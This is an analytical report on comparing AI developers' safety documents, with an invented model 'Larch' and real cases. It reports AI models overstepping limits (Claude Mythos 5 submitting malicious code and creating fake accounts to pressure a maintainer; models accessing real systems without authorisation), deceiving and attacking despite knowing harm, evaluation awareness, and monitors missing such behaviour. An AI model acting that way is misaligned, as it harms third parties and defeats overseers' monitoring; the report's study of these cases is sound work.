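- **Meaning of a term:** The documents use the same word but define it differently. One might count only physical injuries as "incidents", while another also counts data leaks.
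- **Omission:** One document leaves out something that another includes, even though its readers have a recorded concern about it.
- **Contradiction:** The statements concern the same thing, configuration and date, they use the same definitions, and no possibility satisfies both. In symbols, A ∩ B = ∅, where ∅ is the empty set.

Before calling a difference between two statements a contradiction, a reader should check that both describe the same configuration on the same date and use terms in the same way. A difference can also have several causes. If a model's failure rate fell after an update that changed the model and added a filter, the developer would have to test the old model with the new filter to separate the two effects.

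Omissions are the hardest to find, because one document has no statement to compare with the other's. Deciding whether an omission matters also takes judgement. A customer guide need not give the energy used in training unless customers have asked about it, but it should state how often the model fails. The list of stakeholders and concerns therefore also helps readers distinguish a reasonable omission from one that needs explaining.

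### Rounding near a legal threshold

Most differences in precision are harmless. On the EU form, as IBF Solutions reproduces it, a developer whose model has 73 billion parameters gives that figure to the AI Office and the range "50B–100B" to the other two audiences. The exact figure lies within the range, so the entries agree. A suitable correspondence would be "refines", with a method requiring that every exact figure lie within the range given to other readers.

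Rounded figures need more care. One of the form's examples for the AI Office is 1.5 × 10¹³ items of training data. National authorities need only one significant figure, so a developer could give them 2 × 10¹³. That is a third larger, and someone who didn't know the rounding rule might suspect the developer of exaggerating.

The amount of computation used in training can cause a bigger problem. National authorities receive its "order of magnitude", which the form doesn't define. For a model that required 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a developer that dropped the 9.6 would write 10²⁴, while one that rounded to the nearest power of ten would write 10²⁵.

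The choice matters because the EU classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as presenting systemic risk, which brings additional duties (Wikipedia, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The example model is 4% below that threshold.

If the authority knew that the developer had dropped the digits, it could conclude from "10²⁴" that the model was below the threshold. If it knew that the developer had rounded, it couldn't tell from "10²⁵" which side of the threshold the model was on, because the true figure could be anything from about a third of the threshold (3.2 × 10²⁴) to more than three times it (3.2 × 10²⁵). An official who didn't know which rule each developer had used might conclude that one model had taken ten times as much computation as another when both had taken the same amount.

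Even the more precise figure may be an estimate. If the true amount were 5% higher, it would be about 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these models include an annex on training computation. A developer this close to the threshold should explain its method on the form and also give a margin of error.

A written rule would remove the ambiguity in rounding. It could, for example, require writing the number with one digit before the decimal point and reporting only the power of ten. The correct entry would then be 10²⁴, and a computer could flag 10²⁵ as a violation.

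### Documents that agree in pairs but conflict together

Comparing documents two at a time can miss a contradiction. Consider three statements, each from a different document:

1. Safeguard S runs on all traffic to models with a High risk rating.
2. Some customers use model M without S.
3. M has a High risk rating.

Any two of these statements could be true together: 1 and 2 if M had a lower rating, 1 and 3 if every customer's traffic went through S, and 2 and 3 if the company had no rule about S. But statements 1 and 3 together imply that S runs on all traffic to M, which contradicts statement 2. So at least one of the three is false, unless their dates or definitions differ.

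Larger sets of statements can have the same problem. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) includes a proof that, for any integer N ≥ 3, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 facts in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. The proof uses N items, each of which must have one of N − 1 labels. For every pair of items, one fact states that their labels differ. Two labels are enough to satisfy any two of these facts, but satisfying all of them would take N labels.

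With N = 3, the items could be three models, each rated High or Low. Three documents could each compare a different pair of models and state that the two ratings differ. Any two of the documents could both be correct, but not all three, because at least two of the models must share a rating.

With N = 4, there are six facts and three labels. Removing any one fact lets the two items it concerned share a label, so the other five facts can all be true together. Even a reviewer who checked every group of five facts would therefore find no inconsistency.

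Tables of data can have the same problem. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) calls a set of tables globally consistent if one larger table could have produced them all, and gives three small tables that are consistent in pairs but not globally. An AI company could publish tables with the same pattern:

- Vetted customers have unfiltered access, and other customers do not.
- The company keeps logs for customers with filtered access, and not for those with unfiltered access.
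- The company keeps logs for vetted customers, and not for other customers.

Any two of these tables could be correct at once, but not all three. The first two together imply that the company keeps no logs for vetted customers, which contradicts the third.

This result also supports the projective approach. If a developer derives all its tables from one larger table by a routine procedure, those tables must be globally consistent, because the larger table shows how they can all be true together. The larger table could still be wrong.

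Comparing documents in pairs is enough to check their consistency when each gives a range for the same number, such as a model's parameter count. If every two ranges overlap, all of them share at least one value, because the highest lower limit cannot be above the lowest upper limit. A developer should check rules, ratings and exceptions across all the documents at once.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of documents. Six documents form 15 pairs and 42 groups of three or more. A reviewer need not examine each combination, because checking all the claims together shows whether any of them conflict. If they do, the reviewer can look for a smaller set of claims that conflict but would be consistent if any one were removed. That set shows the developer exactly which claims to investigate.

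### A reconciliation for Larch

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, has written three documents. It published a system card in March. In April, it answered a request from the AI Office with the EU form and a voluntary safety annex. It issued a customer guide in June. An employee with access to all three compares them subject by subject and produces the table below.

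| Subject | System card, March | Regulator filing, April | Customer guide, June | Kind of difference | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 70 billion | 73 billion | 50 to 100 billion | Precision | No change needed, because 73 billion fits the other two statements |
| Training computation | Around 10²⁵ operations | 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations | No figure | Precision, near a legal threshold | The card gives the more precise figure and a margin of error |
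| Harmful answers under attack | 20% | 20% and 1% | 1% | Configuration tested | Each document states the filter setting: 20% with it off, 1% with it on |
| Success on long tasks | 90% | 90% | 84% | Date | The guide covers the June update. The developer reruns both versions on the same tasks, confirms the fall and tells customers |
| Serious incidents during the trial | None | Two | None | Meaning of a term | Only the filing counts data leaks. The other documents adopt its definition and report two |
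| Failures that Larch presents as successes | 4% of tasks | 4% of tasks | No mention | Omission | The guide adds a figure for the June version, because deployers have a recorded concern about such failures |
| Use of the content filter | Larch has a High risk rating | The filter runs on all traffic to models with a High rating | Approved security firms can switch the filter off | Contradiction among all three | The filing is wrong. The developer corrects it and informs the AI Office |
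| Training on user data | Only public and licensed text | "User data" box ticked | "We never train on customers' data" | Contradiction or meaning of a term | Unresolved. A named manager must find out whose data the developer used and report by 31 July |

The row on long tasks shows that a difference can be explained and still matter. Both figures were correct when the developer published them, but Larch became less reliable between the two dates. Comparing the figures gave customers a reason to ask why, which they might not have asked if they had read only the latest guide.

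To remedy the conflict over the content filter, the developer could end the exemption, which would make the filing true. It could also circumvent the conflict by keeping the exemption, perhaps because security firms need unfiltered answers to test their defences, and rewriting the rule to mention it. This may be reasonable, but it weakens the commitment in the filing. The AI Office should therefore see both the old and the new wording, because otherwise a developer could remove any contradiction by lowering its standards.

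For user data, it is unclear who counts as a customer. If the developer trained Larch on conversations from a free public app, the guide could be accurate, although the system card would still be incomplete. If it used conversations from companies that were trying Larch before they bought it, the guide is probably false. Companies that build on the model also receive this entry from the EU form, so they could discover the conflict without seeing the rest of the filing. The developer should keep a visible warning on the guide until the manager reports.

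The developer could then write correspondence methods to prevent the same problems from recurring:

- Every attack result must state the filter setting and the model version.
- Every limitation in the filing that matches a deployer's recorded concern must appear in the customer guide, or the developer must record why it does not.
- Every exemption from a safeguard must appear in every document that describes which traffic the safeguard covers.

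Software could check much of the first rule. The second requires someone to judge which limitations match which concerns, and the third requires someone who knows about every exemption.

The explanation of each difference is the weakest part of any reconciliation, because the developer supplies it. A developer could plausibly explain almost any gap between two figures by saying "We tested a different configuration", so a good explanation is one that can be checked. If the filter accounts for the difference between 20% and 1%, the test records should show its setting in each case, and the same attacks, repeated on the same version with the filter off, should again succeed about 20% of the time. If the developer cannot produce the records or repeat the result, the difference should stay in the table as unexplained.

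## What comparisons of frontier AI documents have found

The employee who reconciled Larch's documents could read all three. Outsiders rarely see a real developer's confidential documents, so the most informative comparisons have come from a few evaluators with special access. Watchdogs and journalists have also compared public documents and statements.

### Public and internal versions of one risk report

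Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August and also has a fuller internal version. One section covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

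METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used the internal version to review this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring of its models' actions was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

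This is an omission, one of the six kinds of difference defined for Larch. Anthropic had told the public that its monitoring did not cover all use of its AI agents. It left the details of some weaknesses out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. That is a reasonable precaution, but readers who know only that a weakness exists can't judge how serious it is. METR's one-sentence verdict gave them a better idea of the seriousness without revealing anything an attacker could use, and Anthropic could have included a similar sentence in its report.

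The two organisations also rated the risk "low" for different reasons, which a comparison of the ratings alone would miss. If the risk is low mainly because the model's ability is limited, it could rise with the next, more capable model even if the safeguards stayed the same. A comparison of safety documents therefore needs to cover the arguments as well as the conclusions.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording and improved part of its method after hearing from the company, but kept its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight because they based it solely on the internal report. The review therefore shows how two versions of a document differ, but not how well the monitoring works in practice.

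### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Another section of the same report covers the risk that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the internal version as less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the internal figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

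Public versions are usually less precise than internal ones, as with the parameter ranges on the EU form, but here the public version was more precise. Anthropic's public statement allowed only speed-ups below 2×, while its internal one allowed values on both sides of 2×, so the public received the more definite claim even though the company had less confidence in it. A simple correspondence method would catch such cases by requiring that a public statement not rule out anything the internal version treats as plausible.

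The gap of 0.03 matters mainly because something depends on whether the figure is above or below two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's own measurements suggest that the figure cannot be known so exactly. METR estimated a related quantity, how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks in October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team settled on about twice as fast, but according to Brinsa, 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

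For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided much more than an internal report, including training metrics, scores for unreleased models and time with its researchers. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

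METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is close to what the 42010 draft suggests for unaddressed concerns, because readers can see where the gaps are. They still can't weigh the hidden evidence, and METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Reviews of versions the public had not seen

A reviewer can also read a later draft than the public can. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it. METR had assessed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. When the review came out, the public could not yet read the March version, but METR expected Anthropic's update to the public text to match it "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording".

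The two versions differ in date, and METR handled this well. It published its reviews of both with an appendix on how they differed, and promised a further review if Anthropic's final text changed its opinion. The review of the March version also lists the nonpublic evidence behind it, including a version of the report with five additional passages (METR, 2026). Readers could work out which document each judgement was about, which would have been impossible if METR had referred only to "Anthropic's report".

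The same problem arose in May with Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR (2026) judged that the original did not adequately support its conclusion, and published an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make. In this case the comparison led to a stronger argument in the revised version, so anyone who cites the February report has to say which version they mean.

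Withheld material is not always important to a report's conclusions. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the evaluators' conclusions. The exception could cover a good deal, but the statement gives some reason to think that redactions often hide details that wouldn't change a careful reader's view.

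### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Within days, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that the release broke OpenAI's safety framework and so violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

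The allegation combined three statements:

1. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for any model with a High rating in cybersecurity.
2. GPT-5.3-Codex has a High rating in cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

Any two of these could be true together, but not all three, as with the content filter in the Larch example. OpenAI disputed the first. It had written in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, so on its reading it had broken no rule.

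The documents differed over the meaning of a term if OpenAI is right, but contradicted each other if The Midas Project is. OpenAI described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" and presented the passage in the system card as a clarification. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, compared the documents and replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's defence would be stronger if it had clarified the rule elsewhere. It published the clarification alongside the model, in the document that reports whether the model met the rule. A company that interprets its commitments when it releases a model can make almost any release comply. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, which would have taken little effort and let outsiders object to the new wording on its merits.

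The explanation is also hard to check. OpenAI judged GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's explanation is therefore less secure than one that test records could confirm, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the relevant kind of autonomy.

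OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case shows that a reasonable reader could find a conflict between the documents, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke a commitment.

A second, smaller difference received less attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says that the company was "treating" the model as High and lacked definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. Altman's version is again more definite, but this time it made the model sound more dangerous. Simplifying for a wide audience can evidently distort a claim in either direction.

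Both critics returned to the framework in July 2026, after OpenAI models had acted outside their authorised limits. According to Fortune (2026), Calvin thought a model used inside OpenAI seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical cybersecurity ability, a level at which the company must add safeguards before continuing development. The head of The Midas Project agreed. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that rating and whether it planned the safeguards required at that level. For GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, critics could argue about a specific sentence because the system card gave OpenAI's rating and its reasons.

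### Two accounts of one July test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set several models a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

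UK AISI and Anthropic published different numbers for the same test. The first column below comes from UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, and the second from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October.

| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Several | Claude Mythos 5 only |
| Runs of the challenge | 122 | 43 |
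| Runs with unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations | 10 | 9 |
| Share of runs | 8% | 21% |

The figures agree if Anthropic's 43 runs are among UK AISI's 122 and both organisations counted the same kinds of action. The other models would then have one bad run in 79, or about 1%. The difference is in the configuration tested, since the two documents cover different sets of models. It is harmless once explained, but a reader who took 8% as the rate for Mythos 5 would be wrong by a factor of more than two.

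Anthropic and UK AISI largely agree on the main facts. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which does not seem to minimize the incident. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate inquiries, because the UK AISI team worked closely with Anthropic and the two groups discussed their findings (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). UK AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR for a third review.

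The UK AISI investigation shows how two honest documents about one model could easily appear to conflict. During the original test, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. The researchers edited the summary of the model's work so far, which a model uses to continue a long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With each edited summary, they let the model resume its task, using a simulator in place of the real internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm and whether it was allowed.

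After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

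One evaluator could therefore question Mythos 5 and correctly report that it recognizes when an attack would hurt real people, while another could assign it a task and correctly report that it attacks them anyway. A deployer who read only the first report would badly misjudge how the model behaves at work. Any viewpoint for this concern should require authors to state which method produced each result.

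Even the wording of the question affected the results. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would cause harm, six of the seven models they tested showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. A developer that used the second question could publish a more reassuring result from the same models without misreporting anything.

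Newer Claude models behaved better in reruns of the scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed only about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explained the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that awareness "may" partly explain the good results of Claude Opus 5.5, which more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating its alignment.

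This disagreement fits none of the six kinds. The two sides interpreted much the same results differently, and their views don't contradict each other because training and awareness could both have contributed. A reconciliation table would need an extra category for differences of interpretation, with a note of the evidence that could settle each one. Here, it would help to know how often the newer models attack in runs where they show no sign of suspecting a test. That evidence may become harder to get. UK AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of its study because the model recognized the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

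The investigation is also relevant to METR's doubts about monitoring. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor arguments that the target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that a human programmer using an AI coding assistant might also have. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of other incidents, in which Anthropic noted that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. A careful reader of Anthropic's public documents could therefore have found a reason to doubt the monitoring in an incident analysis, but not in the risk report.

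### How Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents changed

Those other incidents took place in tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic. The partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four.

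Anthropic's first count was wrong because its search of about 141,000 transcripts accidentally left out a set that also had internet access, including one from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

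The counts of three and four differ because they were made at different dates. Anthropic explains the change unusually well, describing what the first search covered, why it failed and how a wider search confirmed the new total. The episode also suggests that preparing documents for an outside reader can expose a mistake before that reader has seen any of them.

Anthropic's explanations of the cause were less consistent. According to Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company's letter to Congress described the incidents as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic's public post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributed these incidents and the UK AISI one to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: the models' motivated reasoning and their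 willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

A member of Congress who had only the letter would probably conclude that fixing the test environment would fix the problem, while a reader of the post would learn that the models also needed work. A defender could argue that the two accounts are compatible because they use "misaligned" differently. On that reading, a model that hacks a stranger's computer to finish a test has the goal its developer gave it, so its goals are not misaligned even if its behaviour is. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later walked the letter back and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled it better.

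Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, and outsiders could easily have assumed that the filters covered all chats. According to The Next Web, the August risk report disclosed that the filters did not run on chats with contractors until April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats. This is a difference in configuration, because "Our models have these filters" would have been true of one route to the models and false of another.

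### How common contradictions are

These cases show that accounts of the same model, test or safeguard sometimes differ in ways that matter, but not how often. Each case was published because somebody noticed a discrepancy, and nobody publishes a list of the sentences that matched. One apparent breach found by The Midas Project would mean something very different if it had checked 200 commitments than if it had checked two, but there is no count of how many it checked.

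The mix of cases is also misleading. Most involve Anthropic, which could mean that its documents are less consistent than other companies' or simply that it has let more outsiders read them. Two of the cases came from Anthropic's own corrections and disclosures. A developer that shared and corrected nothing would barely appear here, so ranking companies by the number of known discrepancies would favor secretive ones.

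The kinds of difference found also depend on who was looking. METR could find omissions because it had the internal text. The Midas Project had only public documents, so it could look for conflicts between them but not for anything OpenAI had left out of both. Contradictions between confidential filings and public reports would be the hardest for any of these groups to find, so their absence from this collection is very weak evidence that they are rare.

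Transparency scorecards such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index rate developers on whether they disclose particular facts, not on whether their disclosures are consistent. A company could score well while giving different answers in two places, because a scorer who has found one answer has little reason to look for another.

Estimating the rate of contradictions would require a random sample. Researchers could list every checkable claim in several developers' system cards, draw some at random, and look for statements on the same subject in each company's framework, customer guides and other documents. Two people would classify each difference separately, and the developers could respond. If 300 independent claims produced no contradictions, researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰,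 or about 5%. If they found 12, the estimate would be 4%, give or take about two percentage points.

Claims from one company are not fully independent, since the same lawyer may have checked them all, so the real uncertainty would be greater. A low rate could also be falsely reassuring. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was over the wording of a single rule, but that rule determined whether a whole set of safeguards applied. Researchers should therefore report separately on the claims that decide whether a developer may release a model, and check all of them instead of a sample.

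## Whether reading from separate viewpoints reveals hidden risks

Comparing published documents can expose conflicts between them. Supporters of separate viewpoints also hope that several accounts of a model will reveal dangers a single account would leave hidden. Whether multiple accounts can do this depends partly on how the danger is hidden.

### Withheld, scattered and unrecognised risks

A risk is withheld if the author knows about it and the reader doesn't. For example, METR saw some monitoring weaknesses only in Anthropic's internal risk report. Anyone who can read both versions will find a withheld risk quickly. Writing more documents doesn't help by itself, and it gives the author more chances to leave the risk out of one.

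A risk is scattered when each document contains only part of it. Suppose the customer guide for Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, recommends it for unattended overnight work. The system card reports that Larch presents some failures as successes, and the regulator filing states that staff review alerts only during office hours. All three statements are accurate, but only someone who reads them together would realize that a false report of success in the evening could go unnoticed until morning. Sometimes the parts also conflict, as with the three statements about Larch's content filter. A developer creates some of these risks by dividing its information among audiences, and comparing the documents partly repairs that problem.

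If nobody has noticed a risk, no document will mention it, so comparing the finished documents can't reveal it directly. Viewpoints can help only if a question in one of them leads someone to run a new test or look again at an old result.

The argument for viewpoints has three premises:

1. People with different concerns ask different questions and so find different problems.
2. Their findings reach somebody who can compare them.
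3. The differences that this person sees are usually signs of risk and not noise.

Finding unrecognised risks depends mainly on the first premise. Finding withheld or scattered risks depends more on the second, because somebody has already written that information down. No published experiment appears to have tested the argument on documents about frontier models, but software engineers and medical researchers have tested parts of it.

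### Reading as a user, designer or tester

In perspective-based reading, several reviewers check the same requirements document, which sets out what a planned program must do. Each reads on behalf of one group that will depend on the document. One acts as a tester and makes up tests for every requirement, another acts as a designer and drafts a design, and a third acts as a user and writes a manual. As they work, they answer set questions, such as whether two requirements would lead the tester to write similar tests with contradictory results. Each reviewer's instructions resemble a 42010 viewpoint because they combine concerns with a method, but reviewers use them to examine an existing document instead of writing a new one.

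*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) reports a test of the technique on professional developers at a NASA software laboratory. Twelve took part in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in a second run in June 1995. They read two general documents, about a bank machine and a parking garage, and two about NASA flight software. The researchers had planted 15 to 29 defects in each document. On the first day, everyone used NASA's usual method. Two days later, each person learned one perspective and applied it to the documents they had not yet seen.

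The developers worked alone, so the researchers estimated how teams would have done by combining the defects that three readers had found and averaging the results over all possible teams. Each perspective team had one user, one designer and one tester. The table gives the percentage of planted defects found. For teams, the p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the method made no difference. For individuals, it is the chance of a difference at least this large under the same assumption.

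| Run and documents | Team, usual method | Team, perspectives | p-value | Individual, usual method | Individual, perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 44.3 | 52.9 | 0.07 | 20.6 | 24.9 | 0.21 |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1 | 31.3 | 0.43 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 0.96 |
| 1995, general | 48.2 | 62.4 | 0.0007 | 24.6 | 32.1 | 0.002 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3 | 85.3 | 0.04 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 0.48 |

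The 1995 result for general documents is the strongest. Teams found 14 percentage points more of the defects, and individuals found 7.5 points more. The individual gain is about 0.65 of the standard deviation between readers, which is a fairly large effect. For the NASA documents in the same run, the individual gain is only about 0.15 of the standard deviation.

The teams could have improved because each member read better, so these results don't show that the perspectives found different defects. Three readers who each found 24.6% of the defects independently would together find 1 − 0.754³, or 57%. Teams using the usual method found 48%, nine points less, because their members tended to notice the same defects. With perspectives, independent readers would together find 69%, and teams found 62%, about six points less. On this rough calculation, reduced overlap explains only about three points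 of the 14-point improvement, and better individual reading explains most of the rest. The shortfall due to overlap also shrank in the other three comparisons, by one to three points.

Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because everyone used the perspectives second and no control group read with the usual method on both days. Basili and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their volunteers may have been unusually keen to improve or may have wanted two days away from work.

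The instructions also worked less well on familiar material. The perspectives overlapped much more on the NASA documents, where several readers were tempted to go back to their old method. "I reverted to what I normally do," one said. A safety engineer asked to read a system card from a hospital's viewpoint might do the same.

### Whether the perspectives find different defects

Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested the first premise more directly in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* In 1998, they assigned 30 fourth-year students at Lund University to read as users, designers or testers, ten in each group. Half of each group read the bank machine document and half read the parking garage one.

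The average reader found about 25% of the known defects, a share similar to that of the NASA developers. The three perspectives did not differ significantly in the share of defects found (p = 0.46), the number found per hour (p = 0.49), or which defects they found (p = 0.65 for the bank machine and 0.91 for the parking garage). Each document had ten defects that were each found by at least one reader from every perspective. Regnell and colleagues concluded that combining perspectives may give no better coverage than using one.

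A result that isn't significant could also mean that the experiment was too small. Regnell and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which each perspective was better at finding a third of the defects, and concluded that their test could detect relatively small differences. But the test was reliable only when a perspective's chance of finding its own kind of defect was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than its chance of finding the others, which is a large gap when the average reader finds 25%. The simulation also gave each perspective ten readers per document, while the real experiment had five, so the test could have missed a useful difference.

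The study's appendix allows a more direct comparison, because it lists which readers found each defect. One defect in the parking garage document was found by four of the five readers in one group, two of the five in another and none in the third. A team with one member from each group would miss this defect 12% of the time, since (1/5) × (3/5) × (5/5) = 0.12. A team of three from a single group, chosen at random, would miss it 37% of the time, so mixing perspectives helps with a defect like this.

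There were too few such defects to give mixed teams much advantage. Averaged over all possible teams of three, mixed teams would have found 47.7% of the defects in the parking garage document, compared with 47.6% for single-perspective teams. For the bank machine document, the figures are about 53% and 52%, excluding one reader whose findings are missing from the list. These estimates come from only 29 students, but they suggest that mixing perspectives had almost no benefit.

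Other experiments are more favourable to the technique as a whole. Regnell and colleagues summarize nine earlier studies, three of which compared perspective-based reading with unguided reading or a team's usual method. All three, including one with 66 participants, found that it helped. One of them, in Kaiserslautern, also found no difference between the perspectives in how well readers detected five classes of defect. In a study of 48 people in Trondheim, more detailed instructions took longer to use than the original ones and didn't help people find more defects, so a longer viewpoint specification isn't necessarily a better one.

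Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments and found no clear positive effect on teams. Teams that read requirements documents from assigned perspectives did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias. According to the documentation for the study's dataset, *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*, Madeyski and Kitchenham later corrected and re-analysed the data, so the exact estimates may have changed.

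A checklist gives every reader the same questions. If it works at least as well as reading from separate viewpoints, the benefit probably comes from having specific questions rather than from dividing them among readers. A frontier developer might then gain a good deal from writing concerns as questions, as 42010 encourages, even if one team answered them all.

However, these experiments test only a weak form of the first premise, because the readers were software engineers and students with similar training who were playing roles. A toxicologist and an investor would bring different knowledge to a system card. The results are therefore a reason to doubt the value of asking one safety team to write from several imagined perspectives, but they are much weaker evidence about consulting people who actually hold those perspectives.

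### Building separate models and merging them

*Do Viewpoints Lead to Better Conceptual Models?* (Easterbrook, Yu and colleagues, 2005) studied the writing of separate accounts, which is closer to what a developer would do under 42010. Two teams modelled the needs of Kids Help Phone, a Canadian charity planning to offer counselling over the internet. Their diagrams showed what each group at the charity wanted and which other groups it depended on to get it.

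Both teams worked from about 140 pages of interviews with 14 people, from the chief executive to counsellors and fundraisers. A team of two graduate students built a single model, while a team of three built a model for each viewpoint and then tried to merge them. Easterbrook and colleagues concluded that merging improved the team's understanding of the problem but took a lot of time, and that the process was more valuable than the merged model. Khatwani, Jin and colleagues (2017) report in *Advancing viewpoint merging in requirements engineering* that the viewpoint team never finished its merged model.

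There is no effect size to report. Each side had only one team, so any difference could have been due to the people. The students who built the models also judged how much they had learned.

Khatwani and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 students in four teams, two for each method. The students modelled a digital library at the University of Cincinnati from 134 short statements of what its users wanted. They also listed hidden assumptions, disagreements between stakeholders, and new requirements. A member of the library project rated the assumptions and disagreements from 1 to 3 without knowing which team had written each one.

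| Average rating | Single-model teams | Viewpoint teams |
|---|---|---|
| How hidden the assumptions were | 1.3 and 1.7 | 2.9 and 3.0 |
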